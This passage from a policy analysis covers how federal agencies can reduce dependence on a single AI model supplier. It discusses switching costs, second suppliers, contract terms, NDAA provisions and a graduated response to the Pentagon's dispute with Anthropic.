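An agency can give a second supplier a signed contract and a security authorization but no regular work, or it can keep that supplier active by giving it a share of the work. Keeping the supplier active costs more, because the agency has to integrate and test two models and train staff on both.

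Suppose an agency loses $4 million in delayed work for each month that an important system is down. Suppose also that rebuilding the system around a new model costs $3 million with no second supplier, $2 million with one under contract but not in use, and $500,000 with one already in use.

| Arrangement | Extra cost per year | Time to switch | Cost of one forced switch | Expected yearly cost if the chance is 5% | If the chance is 25% |
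|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | None | 6 months | $27 million | $1.35 million | $6.75 million |
| Second supplier on paper | $0.5 million | 3 months | $14 million | $1.2 million | $4.0 million |
| Active second supplier | $2 million | 2 weeks | $2.5 million | $2.1 million | $2.6 million |

On these numbers, a single supplier is cheapest when the yearly chance of a forced switch is below about 4%, and an active second supplier is cheapest above 13%. Between those figures, the cheapest option is to have a second supplier under contract but not in use. One of the four labs with Pentagon agreements lost that business in 2026, which is a rate of 25%, but a single case is too little to support an estimate. An agency may also want to switch because a lab has fallen behind its rivals or raised its prices, so the chance of wanting to switch is probably higher than the chance of a political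 dispute.

Whether an agency should pay for an active second supplier depends mostly on how much it would lose while the system was down. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters could do without it for months, so a second supplier would be a waste of money, but a system that helps plan strikes should have one.

The cost of switching models is still poorly known. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated in mid-October, lists the difficulty and cost of changing models among the questions Congress might ask. The Department could answer best, because it has just changed models across its classified networks, but it hasn't published figures on the change.

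### Contract terms that make switching possible

With a common interface, an application sends every request in the same format to a gateway, which passes it to whichever model the agency has chosen. The agency has to either give up features that only one lab offers or support them separately. It will also have to rewrite some instructions, because wording that works well with one model may work badly with another.

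The company that runs the gateway can become the next indispensable supplier. If Palantir's software makes models interchangeable, the Department can easily replace a lab but may struggle to replace Palantir. So the contract should give the government the interface's specification, its instructions, test cases and records of past work in a form that another company can use.

The agency also needs evidence that the replacement works. It could keep a set of its own past cases with agreed answers and run both models on them whenever either changes. Small sets can give misleading results. If one model gets 95% of 500 cases right and another gets 93%, the gap may be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points. About 1,100 cases would be enough to make a two-point gap meaningful. For important systems, the agency should also occasionally switch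 off the main model for a day and have staff work with the replacement. Work will be slower that day, but the test can reveal a missing permission or an instruction that only one person knew about.

An agency that worries a lab will train unwanted limits into its next model can negotiate the right to keep a fixed version. It can then test each new version and keep the old one if it doesn't like the result. Trump's June memorandum already requires agencies to ensure that suppliers can't materially change a model without approval, and a contract can add how long the old version stays available and who pays for the computers that run it. The right is easiest to exercise when the model runs on the government's own systems. If the lab runs it in its own cloud, the agency depends on the lab's willingness to keep the service going.

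Old versions lose value quickly, though. Axios reported that during the D.C. Circuit argument, Judge Katsas said AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". His claim may be too strong for a model that summarizes reports, but in cyber defense a version even a few months old could leave an agency well behind its attackers. A fixed version gives the agency time, perhaps a year, to find another supplier, but shouldn't be its long-term plan.

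The contract should also specify how much notice a supplier must give before withdrawing a model. Replacing Claude in Palantir's Maven system seems to have required four or five months, so 90 days would have been too short, and 180 days seems a reasonable minimum for an important system. Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude during the transition at a nominal price, but an agency shouldn't have to rely on a supplier's goodwill during a dispute. A lab will want an exception for uses it considers dangerous, but a broad exception would make the notice requirement much less useful. The two sides could agree that the lab must keep supporting uses it has already accepted until the notice period ends.

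Notice from the supplier doesn't help when the government causes the interruption. The June export controls on Anthropic's newest models lasted until June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that relied on one of those models would have needed a replacement the day the controls began.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives the most protection against a supplier's withdrawal, because the agency can keep its own copy and no one can change it remotely. But the agency has to provide the hardware, security testing and qualified staff. Open models also usually trail the best closed ones, so they make more sense as a backup that keeps a system running, at lower quality, than as a replacement for every task. Federal policy further narrows the choice, because agencies must try to "maximize the use of AI developed and produced in the United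 States", according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*.

### The rules on lock-in, and what Congress is considering

OMB, the White House's budget office, already tells civilian agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor" by considering where they buy, whether they can move their data and whether systems work together. These instructions are in its memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies to purchases that agencies opened to bidders on or after October 1, 2025, but not to national security systems.

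Lawyers' summaries differ on how binding the memorandum is. An article on JD Supra says it recommends that agencies ask bidders for knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and clear prices. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* says agencies must include contract terms on testing before award and protection from lock-in. Neither summary mentions a duty to have a second supplier, so an agency could apparently follow the memorandum and still depend on one lab.

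A separate rule in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 requires intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms that minimize dependence on proprietary information, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

Congress is considering further rules on military AI in the next annual defense bill. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the two chambers' versions in July. The Senate's Section 1637 would require competition for AI models and cloud services, and would require systems that work together and avoid lock-in. The House's Section 1522 would let the Department ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems. The two provisions could complement each other, since the Department needs a replacement ready if it removes a model on short notice. But if only the House's provision became law, the Department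 could ban platforms without being required to prepare for replacing them.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defense bill, Section 1637 | Require competition and prevent lock-in when the military buys AI models | In the committee's bill; not law |
| House defense bill, Section 1522 | Let the Department ban and remove certain AI platforms | In the House's version in July; not law |
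| H.R. 3434 | Favor competition, open interfaces and several clouds in defense purchases of AI models | Introduced in the House |
| Rep. Sam Liccardo's amendment | Bar agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology | Failed in committee |
| Bipartisan Senate bill, October | Set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors | Proposed |

H.R. 3434 would also penalize contractors that misuse government data, according to Congress Docket's *To provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*. Vincent (2026) covers the October bill in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Liccardo's amendment is the only proposal in the table that would have limited exclusions directly. One objection, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*,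 was that Congress hadn't yet worked out its approach to AI and shouldn't try to do so in an amendment. The amendment also had a practical problem, because a buyer sometimes has good reason to drop a supplier that won't allow a particular use, and officials would have argued about when that amounted to blacklisting.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A new text dated December 8, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes with a joint explanatory statement, which usually means the two chambers have negotiated a compromise. Negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions at this stage, so an official should check the final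 act before relying on either section.

The Senate committee's bill does call for second suppliers of solid rocket motors for certain munitions, Field reports. A rocket motor is easier to specify than an AI model, and two factories can build the same design. But the reason for the rule, that one supplier's failure shouldn't stop the military from fighting, also applies to an AI model in a command system.

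Other parts of the Senate bill could make disputes less likely or easier to settle. The Senate Armed Services Committee says the bill would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, including standards for human judgment and a list of prohibited uses. If Congress set those limits, they would bind the military whichever lab it bought from, and a lab would have less reason to insist on its own. The committee also wants a study of how to bring commercial online software onto classified networks, where a lack of approved suppliers gave Anthropic its strong position.

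### A graduated response to a dispute over terms

When a supplier refuses a term, officials can respond in proportion to the problem. The wider the exclusion, the more they should have to show:

| What the government stops | What officials should have to show |
|---|---|
| One use of the model | The use is lawful and needed, and the supplier won't allow it |
| Its use in one system | A test or an incident shows that the limit could interfere with that system's work |
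| New orders and renewals | Another supplier can meet the need, and the reason isn't the company's public statements |
| All use by the agency | A replacement has passed its tests, and officials have estimated the cost of removal |
| Use in contractors' work for the agency | Specific evidence that the supplier could interfere and might do so, and that the narrower steps wouldn't be enough |
| All the company's federal business | Deception, sabotage or hostile control, judged by someone outside the dispute after the company has replied |

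The upper rows are ordinary purchasing decisions, and officials should be able to make them quickly. From the row on contractors' work down, the decisions also affect other companies' choices and the supplier's reputation, so officials need evidence about the supplier's likely conduct, and a disagreement over terms isn't enough. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that supported Anthropic in court, accepts that the government may decline to contract with a company that can't meet its terms. It objects that officials then blacklisted the company across the government, which also limited the products agencies could use to serve taxpayers.

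The Department could have started by addressing only the two uses Anthropic refused. xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems four days before the ban, so officials could have reserved any such work for Grok once it was ready and kept Claude for summarizing reports. If that proved unworkable, they could have let Anthropic's contract end while they brought in other models. Instead, Trump and Hegseth skipped to the last option in the table in one afternoon.

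The government has good reasons to want a clean break with a supplier that refuses some uses. One model may run inside dozens of systems, and staff in a crisis shouldn't have to remember which model allows which task. If five suppliers each refused two different uses, staff could have ten exceptions to track. A gateway could automatically send each request to a model that permits it, but only if someone had labeled the request correctly, and disputed uses are often hard to label.

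Officials also worry that a partial exclusion would encourage other labs to refuse uses. If a lab that refuses a use loses only that use, every lab can refuse something and lose little. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government feared further red lines and had to act quickly. Narrower steps take time, and the supplier stays in the military's systems in the meantime. If officials have lost trust in a company, giving it months of partial access makes little sense to them. A single order is also easier for contractors to follow than a list of permitted and forbidden uses.

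These are strong reasons for the Department itself to stop using a model, even over one disputed term, but weaker reasons to label the supplier a security risk, since a buyer with tested replacements can switch suppliers without the label. The need for speed is also a less convincing reason for the label when the same order lets the military keep using the model for six months.

An emergency rule could meet the need for speed. The Secretary could immediately suspend a supplier from particular systems for 30 days if he identified a specific danger in writing. The company would get the unclassified evidence within a few days and have time to reply. An official who had taken no part in the contract talks would then decide whether to lift the suspension, keep it for those systems, or start a wider exclusion. If officials couldn't describe the danger by the end of the 30 days, the suspension would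 lapse, though they could still decline to renew the contract.
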